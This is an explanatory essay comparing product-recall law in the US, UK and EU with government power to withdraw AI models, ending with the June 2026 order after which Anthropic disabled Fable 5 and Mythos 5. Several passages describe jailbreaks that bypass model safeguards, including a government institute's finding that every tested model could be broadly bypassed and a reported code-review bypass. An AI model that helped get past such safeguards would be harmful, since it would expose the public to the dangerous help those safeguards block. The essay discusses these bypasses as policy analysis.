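# Product-recall law as a model for government power to withdraw AI models

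## What is a product recall, and why compare AI withdrawal with it?

A product recall is an action that a manufacturer or public authority takes when goods people already have turn out to be dangerous or to break a safety rule. Owners sometimes return the product for a refund, but they may instead keep it and receive a warning letter, a free repair or a replacement part. A withdrawal stops further supply, so shops remove the product from sale and the manufacturer stops shipping it. Both are strong forms of corrective action, the general term for any step that removes or reduces a product's danger.

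AI withdrawal invites comparison with product recall because developers mostly release AI models the way manufacturers release toasters, without a government license, and some dangers come to light only in use. Many models run on the developer's servers and customers reach them over the internet, so withdrawing one means ending access to it. Whether a government should be able to demand that became a practical question in June 2026, when an export-control order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline, as Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Lawmakers have had about half a century to work out how much danger an authority must show to order a product recall, what hearing the maker gets and who bears the cost, but they have barely begun to answer those questions for AI.

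### One word, several meanings

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household and other consumer goods; the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), vehicles and their equipment; and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices, food and medicines.

These agencies use the word "recall" differently. CPSC staff apply it to any program of repair, replacement, refund or warning. The FDA applies it when a firm removes or corrects a product that the agency considers unlawful and would take legal action over. If the violation is minor or there is none, the FDA uses the term "market withdrawal", so it treats a withdrawal as less serious than a recall. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?*, reviewed some 500 papers and reports, interviewed 25 practitioners, and found the language inconsistent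 across product types and countries, and at times contradictory. Representatives of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency told them that the industry liked the term "recall" least because of its bad associations, and that avoiding it could play down the danger to consumers.

British and EU law use both words more strictly. The UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 define a recall as a measure meant to get a product back from consumers, and a withdrawal as one meant to keep it from reaching them. A repair at the owner's home fits neither definition and is classed as another corrective action. So a software fix that leaves every product with its owner can count as a recall in the US but not in the EU.

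The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems, adapts recall and withdrawal to software. The European Commission's original proposal defined the recall of an AI system only as its return to the provider, which makes little sense for a service that runs on the provider's servers. The final Article 3(16) adds, as Perez notes, the "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Cutting off a hosted system that businesses already use would therefore count as a recall under the Act, although people would call it a withdrawal in ordinary speech and in most writing on AI. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority for more than private purposes, so the definition of recall fits a bank's chatbot better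 than one that someone uses only privately.

### From a warning to a refund

Recall law lets an authority match its response to the danger. If it is worried about a space heater, it can ask for a warning, then a repair, then a stop to sales, then refunds. In a 2025 review for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski surveys recent scholarship on AI remedies and describes this as an escalating toolkit. She reports that it is meant to protect the public from mass harm while keeping a useful product available, even if it carries some risk.

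Most recalls happen without a formal order. The same review notes that regulators may mandate a recall, but that companies often act voluntarily or after a nudge. Even a voluntary recall happens under some pressure, because the company knows that the agency can open proceedings and order a remedy, and that a public fight over a dangerous product is expensive even for a firm that wins it. The agency gets a quicker result than it would through proceedings. The two sides bargain largely over what an order would contain.

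The US government and AI developers now bargain much as regulators and manufacturers do over recalls, but without a recall statute. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT 5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. This was a delay before release, not a withdrawal. According to Perez, the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements with the developers.

### Recall by software update

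Tesla's 2023 software recall shows how a regulator and a company bargain over a recall, and how little a recall can disrupt the product. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Tesla cars with the Autosteer steering-assistance feature switched on. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022. Between October 16 and December 4, 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss what Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) calls "expectations to address the agency's concerns through a voluntary recall". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but on December 5 it decided to recall the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

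The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, and Tesla listed all of them as having the defect. The remedy was a free over-the-air update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The recall took no car off the road. Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 vehicles by the first quarter of 2024, and by the end of 2025 the count in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) was 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent. After two years, about 23,700 cars still had no recorded fix, even though the update was delivered over the internet.

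The defect is more relevant to AI models than the way it was repaired. Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", even though nothing in the cars had broken. Governments similarly worry that a user will bypass an AI model's safeguards, which is called a jailbreak, and get help that the safeguards should block. The parallel is limited because a determined attacker is trying to defeat the safeguards, while an inattentive driver is not. Still, the Tesla case is a precedent for treating weak protection against foreseeable misuse as a safety defect in the product, and not only as the user's fault.

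Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the term "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for software updates. Astvansh and colleagues describe the earlier dispute behind that remark. In 2021 Tesla changed its Autopilot software without telling NHTSA or the affected owners, and NHTSA reminded the company that the law requires manufacturers to start a recall by notifying the agency. The recall label meant that Tesla had to describe the defect in a public filing, write to owners and report its progress every quarter. An AI developer that quietly patches a hosted model leaves no such record unless another law applies, such as California's incident-reporting rule for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

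California used a different power against Cruise, a driverless taxi company, two months before the Tesla recall. After one of Cruise's taxis dragged a pedestrian, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment on October 24, 2023. Cruise had to stop its driverless service in the state, and it could not resume with a software update alone because it needed its permits back. The department had this power because California requires a permit to run driverless cars. Frontier models in the United States have no equivalent permit, and Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides that its section on these models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Recall is the natural comparison for them because it was developed for products that reach the market without individual permission.

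### Which AI products existing law covers

Recall law already applies to AI that is part of a regulated product. Tesla listed the defective component in its filing as "Vehicle Software", and NHTSA handled it like any other faulty part. The FDA's authority depends on intended use. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease can be a medical device even without hardware, although Congress has exempted some kinds. The FDA will usually have no authority over a general chatbot that answers medical questions if its maker claims no medical purpose for it.

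The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the CPSC's statute, is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI model, though it might seem to cover whatever other recall laws do not. It defines a consumer product as an "article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use, in the home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. It excludes cars, medical devices and several other goods that have their own regulators. The CPSC could act against a talking toy with a chatbot inside, because the toy is clearly an article, but the model that supplies its answers from a distant data center is much harder to describe as an article or a component of one. A lawyer could argue that the model functions as a component, or that the personal-use part of the definition covers AI assistants. But Congress was writing about objects, and a regulator that stretched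 "article" to cover remote access to a computer program should expect a lawsuit.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed US statutes that the government might use to oversee frontier models. They deliberately erred on the side of including too many, listing the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers and even the rules on dangerous biological agents, but they included no product-recall statute. They rated the export-control rules as likely to see further use, two years before the order against Anthropic. The omission of recall law is only weak evidence about recall, because they were asking how to track and license models and hardware, not how to withdraw a model already in use.

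It is also unclear whether European general product law covers AI models. The 2023 EU regulation covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not it connects to other items, and requires those assessing its safety to consider functions that learn and evolve. That plainly includes a smart speaker, but it is less clear that it includes a model that isn't part of an item. EU lawmakers expressly included software when they rewrote the Product Liability Directive in 2024, but that directive governs compensation for injuries and gives nobody the power to recall a product. For general-purpose models, the EU relies instead on the AI Act, whose Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. However, Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI "systems", not "models", so what recalling a model involves is partly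 a matter of inference. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, which leaves general product law and the rules for particular sectors.

### Two remedies under one name

US regulators have made companies destroy AI models, though under consumer-protection law rather than recall law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first did so in the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. Its order of November 25, 2019 required the firm to delete the personal information it had collected and any work product that came from that information, "including any algorithms or equations" (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is the surrender of gains from wrongdoing. The law firm Mintz (2024) credits FTC commissioner Rebecca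 Kelly Slaughter with the idea that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from an algorithm built on it.

The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid does not fit that explanation. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition in its stores was unfair. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, point out that the alleged wrong was the use of the technology, not unlawful data collection. The court order of February 2024 still required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and videos it had gathered for the system and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties that had received the data to do the same. It also barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years.

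Christina Lee, who teaches law at the University of San Diego, concludes that the FTC has been using two remedies that look alike. In her abstract for the Future of Privacy Forum's *16th Annual Privacy Papers for Policymakers*, she distinguishes data-based deletion, which remedies a wrong in how a model was made, from use-based deletion, which addresses harm from what the model does. Cambridge Analytica is an example of data-based deletion, which follows the logic of disgorgement. Rite Aid is an example of use-based deletion, which Lee groups with product recall. Recalls are meant to keep products that may hurt many people off the market, whether or not anyone misbehaved. According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, a recall requires evidence of "a pattern of hazardous defect", but not proof of intent or even wrongful conduct.

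The distinction matters because the two remedies can apply to different models. A government could order data-based deletion of a harmless model trained on stolen data, or recall a dangerous model that was trained legally. The remedies also need different limits. Wilf-Townsend criticizes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a little tainted data is enough to require deleting a whole model. He would ask, among other things, how much of the model's value came from that data. That is a sensible question about ill-gotten gains, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe. For a dangerous model, the useful question is whether a milder step would remove the danger.

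Lee's account is persuasive about the purpose of the Rite Aid order, but it offers less as a source of legal power, because the FTC still had to allege that Rite Aid broke the law. An agency with a true recall power could act against a maker that had done nothing unlawful, which the FTC cannot do. A recall also normally begins with the maker, whereas Rite Aid was a user of facial recognition in its own shops. Deletion is all or nothing, while recall law starts with warnings and repairs. Lee thinks deletion is often the wrong remedy, partly because it burdens innocent businesses that rely on the same model.

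### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, has tried to measure how often anything stops a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms and near harms. He developed his questions on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213, 972, or about 80 percent, involved no stop of any kind.

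Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies withdrew 76 systems, agencies or governments halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32 cases. Perez judged that a stop was possible in 632 of the incidents without one, but that something was missing. In 506 of those, it was legal or institutional authority. In cases of physical harm, the gap was legal in only 20 percent and mostly technical in the rest.

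The 80 percent figure does not show that four in five harmful systems stayed in service, because Perez did not count a withdrawal that followed a completed harm. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded the case as having no stop. Many recalls also happen after an injury, to prevent the next one. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since Perez did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

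The findings have other limitations. The database holds only publicly reported incidents, so a danger that someone averted quietly is unlikely to appear in it. The two coders agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez also changed the coding in five of 24 cases on which both had agreed, though he had weighted that sample toward hard cases. The finding about missing authority is the least certain, because he used a rule that coded deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. A reader who thinks reliable screening of such material is technically out of reach would move many of those cases to the other category.

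Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop it. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two instruments from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam. Only Article 93(1)(c) of the EU Act applies to a general-purpose model itself. Perez left out laws on existing activities that now happen to involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey excludes NHTSA's authority over Tesla's software. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026 and Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a system down after a defined incident.

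## How much danger must be shown before a product can be recalled?

Most recall laws, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, let the authority act before an incident occurs. The decision depends on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, which an agency can sometimes judge from tests or engineering evidence. In practice, though, regulators have relied heavily on counts of past failures, which are little help in preventing a disaster that has not happened yet.

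### Household products

The CPSC can order a recall when a product presents a "substantial product hazard". As of November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* section defined this as either a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of the pattern of defect, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk "or otherwise". The CPSC has written no safety rule for general-purpose AI models, so a case against one would have to be based on a defect.

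Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules (2019), any one of the listed factors can be enough, because the agency reads the word "or" literally. Even a single defective product can qualify if the injury it might cause is serious or likely. The agency doesn't need a record of injuries either. One of its examples is a power tool sold without adequate warnings, which is defective because foreseeable misuse could cause an injury, even though nobody has reported one. Another is a garage fan that fails to clear carbon monoxide for unknown reasons, which is defective because people rely on it.

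A product can be dangerous without being defective, however. The Commission gives the example of a knife, which must be sharp to be useful, and whose usefulness outweighs the risk of injury. An AI developer would probably make the same argument, since a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. The government would do better to argue that the defect lies in the safeguards, since nobody benefits from a safeguard that fails.

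In the most urgent cases, the CPSC can go straight to a federal court, which can order anything from a public notice to a recall with refunds. These cases involve an "imminently hazardous" product, which the U.S. Code defines as one that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The definition does not mention a defect, although the word "unreasonable" lets the maker argue again that the product is useful. Congress did not define "imminent". Because the word describes the risk rather than the injury, the agency could argue that a danger is imminent as soon as people are exposed to it, even if nobody can say when the injury will come.

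### Vehicles and the number of failures

NHTSA must show that a vehicle or part has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute defines "defect" circularly, to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", so the courts had to supply a test.

General Motors had sold about 200,000 pickups with a type of wheel that could fail suddenly, and it blamed owners who overloaded their trucks with campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. It argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, while GM wanted to count only failures within its own weight limits. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) rejected both positions for the federal appeals court in Washington. He held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant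 number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary wear do not count. If the part should last as long as the truck, the government does not have to prove why it failed, and the maker can avoid a finding of defect only by proving gross, unforeseeable abuse. The court sent the case back because GM might still be able to prove such abuse.

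In guidance on automated driving technology, NHTSA (2016) explains that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. It says that whether a number qualifies depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, how much the part matters to safety and how severe the harm is.

NHTSA's decision of April 29, 2026, *Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect*, relied on twelve ruptures that had killed ten people and severely injured two. The agency could not estimate how many of the inflators were in use. The Chinese company whose mark they carried said they might be counterfeit, and NHTSA replied that it did not have to prove who made them. It also pointed out that every inflator of this kind known to have been in a crash had ruptured, though it would probably never have heard about one that worked properly. The agency rarely issues a formal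 recall order, as the title of a 2026 note by the law firm Sidley indicates: *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*.

The other dispute involved far more inflators. In April 2023, NHTSA asked the manufacturer ARC to recall inflators it had tentatively found defective. ARC Automotive (2023) objected that a handful of ruptures among 67 million inflators did not show a systemic defect. In December 2024, nine years after it began investigating, NHTSA put off a decision on nearly 50 million of them and went back to gathering information, as Fortune (2024) reported. A few deaths can therefore be enough for a recall when nobody knows how many products are in use, but may not be enough when the maker can point to millions that have worked.

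NHTSA needs a failure count only when it does not know the cause of a hazard. Its 2016 guidance applies this rule to software, stating that when the agency does know the cause, a defect exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". The agency must then show that the risk is unreasonable. This usually requires it to expect a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, but an "exceedingly small" number is enough if the hazard is grave enough. That phrase comes from a 1977 D.C. Circuit case about GM carburetors that could cause engine fires. The court accepted such a small number partly because nobody disputed that some fires would happen.

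### Takata's first rupture

The recall of Takata's air bags shows the danger of waiting for a pattern of failures before recalling a product. In May 2004, an inflator ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Takata received photographs of it in June 2005 and concluded from them that the rupture was an anomaly, according to *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015), a timeline for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Honda and Takata gave NHTSA the same explanation. Another inflator ruptured in Arizona in February 2007, and three more ruptured in South Carolina, Puerto Rico and California by the end of 2008.

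Honda began its first recall over Takata air bag inflator ruptures in 2008. It covered only 3,940 vehicles, according to *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures*, an account by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. NHTSA opened an investigation in November 2009 but examined only the scope and timing of two earlier recalls, and closed it six months later. By March 2015, recalls had reached 11.5 million vehicles. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Takata still could not identify a root cause after more than 100 injuries and eight deaths attributed to its air bags.

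The first recalls came after repeated ruptures but before anyone had explained them, and they were small because nobody knew which other inflators were dangerous. Three independent investigations later found the cause, and NHTSA confirmed their findings in 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, moisture and fluctuating high temperatures broke down the ammonium nitrate propellant over the years until it burned too fast. NHTSA could then schedule recalls of inflators that had not yet ruptured, because it knew they would become unsafe with age.

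NHTSA had also shifted the burden of proof to Takata. Under a November 2015 consent order, the agency could make Takata recall its remaining ammonium nitrate inflators unless the company showed that they were safe or that it had found the root cause of the ruptures. Takata had until the end of 2018 to do so for inflators without a drying agent and until the end of 2019 for those with one. This is a useful precedent for AI, where an outside agency may find it very hard to prove that a model is dangerous and the developer has most of the evidence. But Takata agreed to the order after a decade of ruptures, and a developer with no such record would have less reason to accept a similar one.

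### Medical devices that use AI

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* section, the FDA must order a halt to a device's distribution and use if it finds "a reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious health consequences or death. It can add a recall later. The statute sets no numerical threshold for a "reasonable" probability and does not require any past injury.

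The FDA must prove more to get patients a repair or refund than to stop a device altogether. To order a repair or refund, it must find that the device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health and that a warning would not be enough. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the device fell short of the state of the art when the maker designed or built it, and that careless users did not cause the risk. If a similar law covered AI models, a developer whose safeguards were as good as anyone's could use that as a defense against an order to repair the model or refund its customers, but not against an order to stop.

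FDA recalls also give some evidence of how AI products fail in use. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, or about 6 percent of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, with 109 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

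That suggests many faults show up soon after doctors start using a device. But the sample included many recently authorized devices, which could only have had early recalls, and this raises the share of recalls that were early. A recall of an AI-enabled device can also involve a fault unrelated to its AI. The link with missing validation is a correlation. The count also includes only problems that someone noticed, so a model that slowly became less accurate for one group of patients might not appear in it.

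Makers keep changing their AI devices, so evidence about last year's version may not apply to this year's. Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result each must reach, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. The plan also gives the FDA a standard to enforce. If an update misses its agreed accuracy target, the maker has broken a commitment, and the FDA can establish that without waiting for patients to be harmed.

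### Britain and the European Union

An authority does not have to show a defect to require a recall under the UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005. It needs reasonable grounds for believing that the product is dangerous, and must also conclude that milder measures would not be enough. A product is dangerous unless, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks that are compatible with its use and acceptable given a high level of protection. The authority can skip some of the usual preliminary steps if there is a "serious risk", defined as one that requires rapid intervention. The definition expressly includes risks whose effects are not immediate.

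The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product rules through regulations, but it did not itself replace this test. The 2005 test applies in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's General Product Safety Regulation.

The EU's AI Act has one test for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. Article 79 covers systems and takes its definition of risk from the EU's general law on market surveillance. A system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable in its intended or foreseeable use. A national authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate the system, and if it finds a breach of the Act, it can require correction, withdrawal or recall. Article 82 extends these powers to systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

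Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand safety measures for a general-purpose model if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread widely. The Commission does not have to show past harm. For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the only stated condition is that the step be "necessary and appropriate". This is vaguer than the condition for safety measures, although it would be strange for the Commission to withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a safeguard. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

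### A common injury and a rare disaster

A hypothetical example shows where these tests differ. Suppose a household product has 2 million users and a fault that injures 1 in 10,000 of them over a year. Those 200 injuries would be enough for complaints and hospital reports to reveal a pattern. Now suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but it has about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without a disaster, and a disaster would become more likely than not only after about 69 years. Anyone judging the model by its record alone would probably conclude that it was safe.

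The table sets aside whether each law covers the product at all, and asks only whether the danger would be enough.

| Test | Product with 200 injuries | Model with a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC: substantial product hazard | Yes, if the injuries are more than minor | Possibly: severity alone can be enough, but the agency must prove a defect |
| CPSC: imminent hazard | Only if the injuries are severe | Arguable: the harm is grave, but "imminent" is in doubt |
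| NHTSA: safety defect | Yes, if the failures endanger people | Doubtful without a known cause, and the disaster will probably not happen |
| FDA: reasonable probability | Only if the injuries are serious | Unclear: the statute does not say whether 1% is enough |
| UK: dangerous product | Yes, unless the risk is an acceptable minimum | Probably, and the risk could also be "serious" |
| EU AI Act: Article 79 (systems) | Not an AI system | Probably, if the risk comes from foreseeable use |
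| EU AI Act: Article 93 (models) | Not an AI model | Yes, if an evaluation supports the estimate |

NHTSA's test comes closest to ruling out action against the model. The carburetor case allowed a recall over very few injuries, but the judges were sure there would be some. With the model, the most likely number of deaths in any year is zero, and the average of 100 comes entirely from the small chance of a catastrophe. A court could sensibly extend the carburetor ruling by deciding that 100 expected deaths are unreasonable however they are distributed.

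The example also assumes the agency knows that the chance is 1 percent, which is the hardest part to establish. With the household product, an agency can divide the number of injuries by the number of users. For the model, it would have to combine test results with guesses about how many people want to cause a disaster and what else might stop them. With no failure record to settle the matter, one expert might put the chance at 1 percent and another at 1 in 10,000. The lower estimate would cut the expected toll from 100 deaths a year to one.

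### Should a failed safeguard be enough?

Because the yearly chance is so hard to estimate, a regulator might base its decision on test results. It could act when a model shows a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon, or when testers get past the safeguards that should block that help. Existing law offers some support for this approach. NHTSA treats a known cause of failure in software as a defect before anything has failed on the road, and a bypass that testers can repeat looks much like a known cause. Tesla's recall rested on controls that were too weak to prevent foreseeable misuse. It also makes little sense to wait for a pattern of failures when the first could kill thousands of people.

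A failed safeguard is a better trigger for recalling an AI model than a dangerous capability alone. The capability may also be useful, like a knife's sharp edge, and the developer may have restricted it well enough that hardly anyone can misuse it. A failed safeguard is evidence that the restriction does not work.

Almost any model would fail such a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a broadly effective bypass for every system it had tested. If one bypass were enough, a government could withdraw any capable model it liked. But some bypasses were much harder to find than others. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. So a regulator could ask how much skill and time a bypass takes, how much dangerous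 help it gives, and whether the developer can close it. Leventhal drew a similar line for the truck wheels. GM had to allow for some overloading, but he thought it would defy common sense to call a wheel defective because it collapsed under four times its specified load. The comparison is imperfect because truck owners do not study a wheel in order to break it, while attackers do look for bypasses and can share them, so the difficulty of finding a bypass may protect the public only until someone publishes one.

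The developer can also object that comparable models remain on sale. US vehicle law gives this objection some weight, since the failure rate of comparable parts helps decide whether a part is defective. The British regulations cover only the reverse situation, in which a product is not considered dangerous merely because a safer one exists. Neither rule gives a maker immunity just because its competitors' products are equally bad.

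The objection is stronger as an argument about what a withdrawal would achieve. Suppose, in the invented example, that nine times out of ten the person who would have caused the disaster could do it with a rival model instead. Withdrawing the first model would save an expected 10 lives a year instead of 100. Withdrawing every comparable model would save many more. The Takata recalls, which covered cars from ten manufacturers, are a precedent for acting against a shared danger. A government that withdraws only one model should have to explain why that model is more dangerous than the ones it leaves on sale.

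## What hearing and review should the maker get?

An explanation from the government helps the maker little unless the maker can challenge it before someone who can reverse the order. All recall laws give makers that chance, but at different times, so they differ on whether a product that may be dangerous stays on sale during the dispute.

### Before the order or after it

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC can normally order a recall only after offering the maker a formal hearing. The hearing resembles a trial, with witnesses, cross-examination and an administrative law judge, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court. This process can take years. In July 2021, the CPSC filed a complaint against Amazon over goods that outside sellers had sold through its site, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. It issued its final order in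 January 2025. Amazon had already stopped selling the goods, and much of the dispute was about whether it was legally their distributor.

If a product is still on sale, the CPSC can ask a federal court to halt its distribution for up to 30 days at a time while the hearing continues. Since 2008, the agency has also been able to order a recall without the formal hearing if it has already sued over an imminent hazard.

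NHTSA's procedure is less formal. The agency makes an initial decision that a defect exists, sends the maker the information behind it and publishes a notice. It must then let the maker and other interested people present facts and arguments before it makes a final decision and orders a recall. A maker that still disagrees can refuse, at the risk of fines. The government then has to prove the defect to a federal judge, as it tried to do with GM's truck wheels. While such a case is pending, NHTSA can make the company send owners a provisional notice of the alleged danger.

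The FDA can order a maker to halt a device before holding a hearing. The order takes effect immediately and requires the maker to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using the device. The FDA must offer the maker an informal hearing within ten days. It can add a recall only after that, and it must cancel the order if the grounds were inadequate. An AI law could also have two stages, starting with a quick suspension that the developer can reverse in minutes and requiring a hearing before anything more lasting.

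In Britain, an authority planning a recall notice under the 2005 regulations must normally give the maker seven days' warning. During that week, the maker can insist that the authority get advice from an independent person chosen by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators. The adviser considers whether the product is dangerous and whether a recall would be proportionate. The authority must take account of the advice but need not follow it. If the risk is serious, the authority can skip these steps. If it has no time to hear the maker before serving the notice, it must do so afterwards. The maker then has 21 days to ask a court to change or cancel the notice, and seven days to ask it to suspend the recall in the meantime.

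The hearing rules in the EU's AI Act come from the EU's general market surveillance law. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible and then promptly review its decision. Once a national authority orders corrective action on an AI system, the provider has at most 15 working days to carry it out.

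Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the same right to a hearing. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it uses Article 93, and can make the provider's commitments binding instead of withdrawing the model. A provider has two months to challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

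### When the US Constitution allows action first

An American statute that let an agency halt a model before any hearing would have to satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take property without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide whether a later hearing is enough. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much added safeguards would reduce it, and what the government would lose by waiting. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his written answers. The Court held that they could do so before giving him an oral hearing, partly because this kind of evidence is usually reliable.

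*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a recall. Federal inspectors could shut a strip mine on the spot if they found an immediate danger to the public or a threat of significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the power. Congress had given the inspectors reasonably specific criteria, and a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. A shutdown also lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

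A court would probably uphold a similar power over AI models, because delay could allow great harm. But the risk of a mistake is higher than in mining. An inspector can see an unstable slope, while judging a model's danger depends on test results that experts may interpret differently. Even a few hours of technical discussion before the order could prevent some errors, and it would be little burden on the government unless the danger is growing by the hour.

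### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic publicly released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company had built it on Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities it had considered too dangerous for wide release, and had added safeguards to block access to those abilities. The government helped test the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

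Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that the government did not publish. He required the company to get a license before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign national access to them, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. If Commerce did not already know that a restriction on foreigners would also cut off Americans, it would have learned this from a short conversation with the company.

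Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The immediate cause was a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which it described as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. A demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5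 without finding a method that broadly defeated its safeguards. Days earlier, Quartz (2026) had reported that Anthropic was calling on Congress to give the government authority to block dangerous deployments. The company objected that this order did not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security. Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

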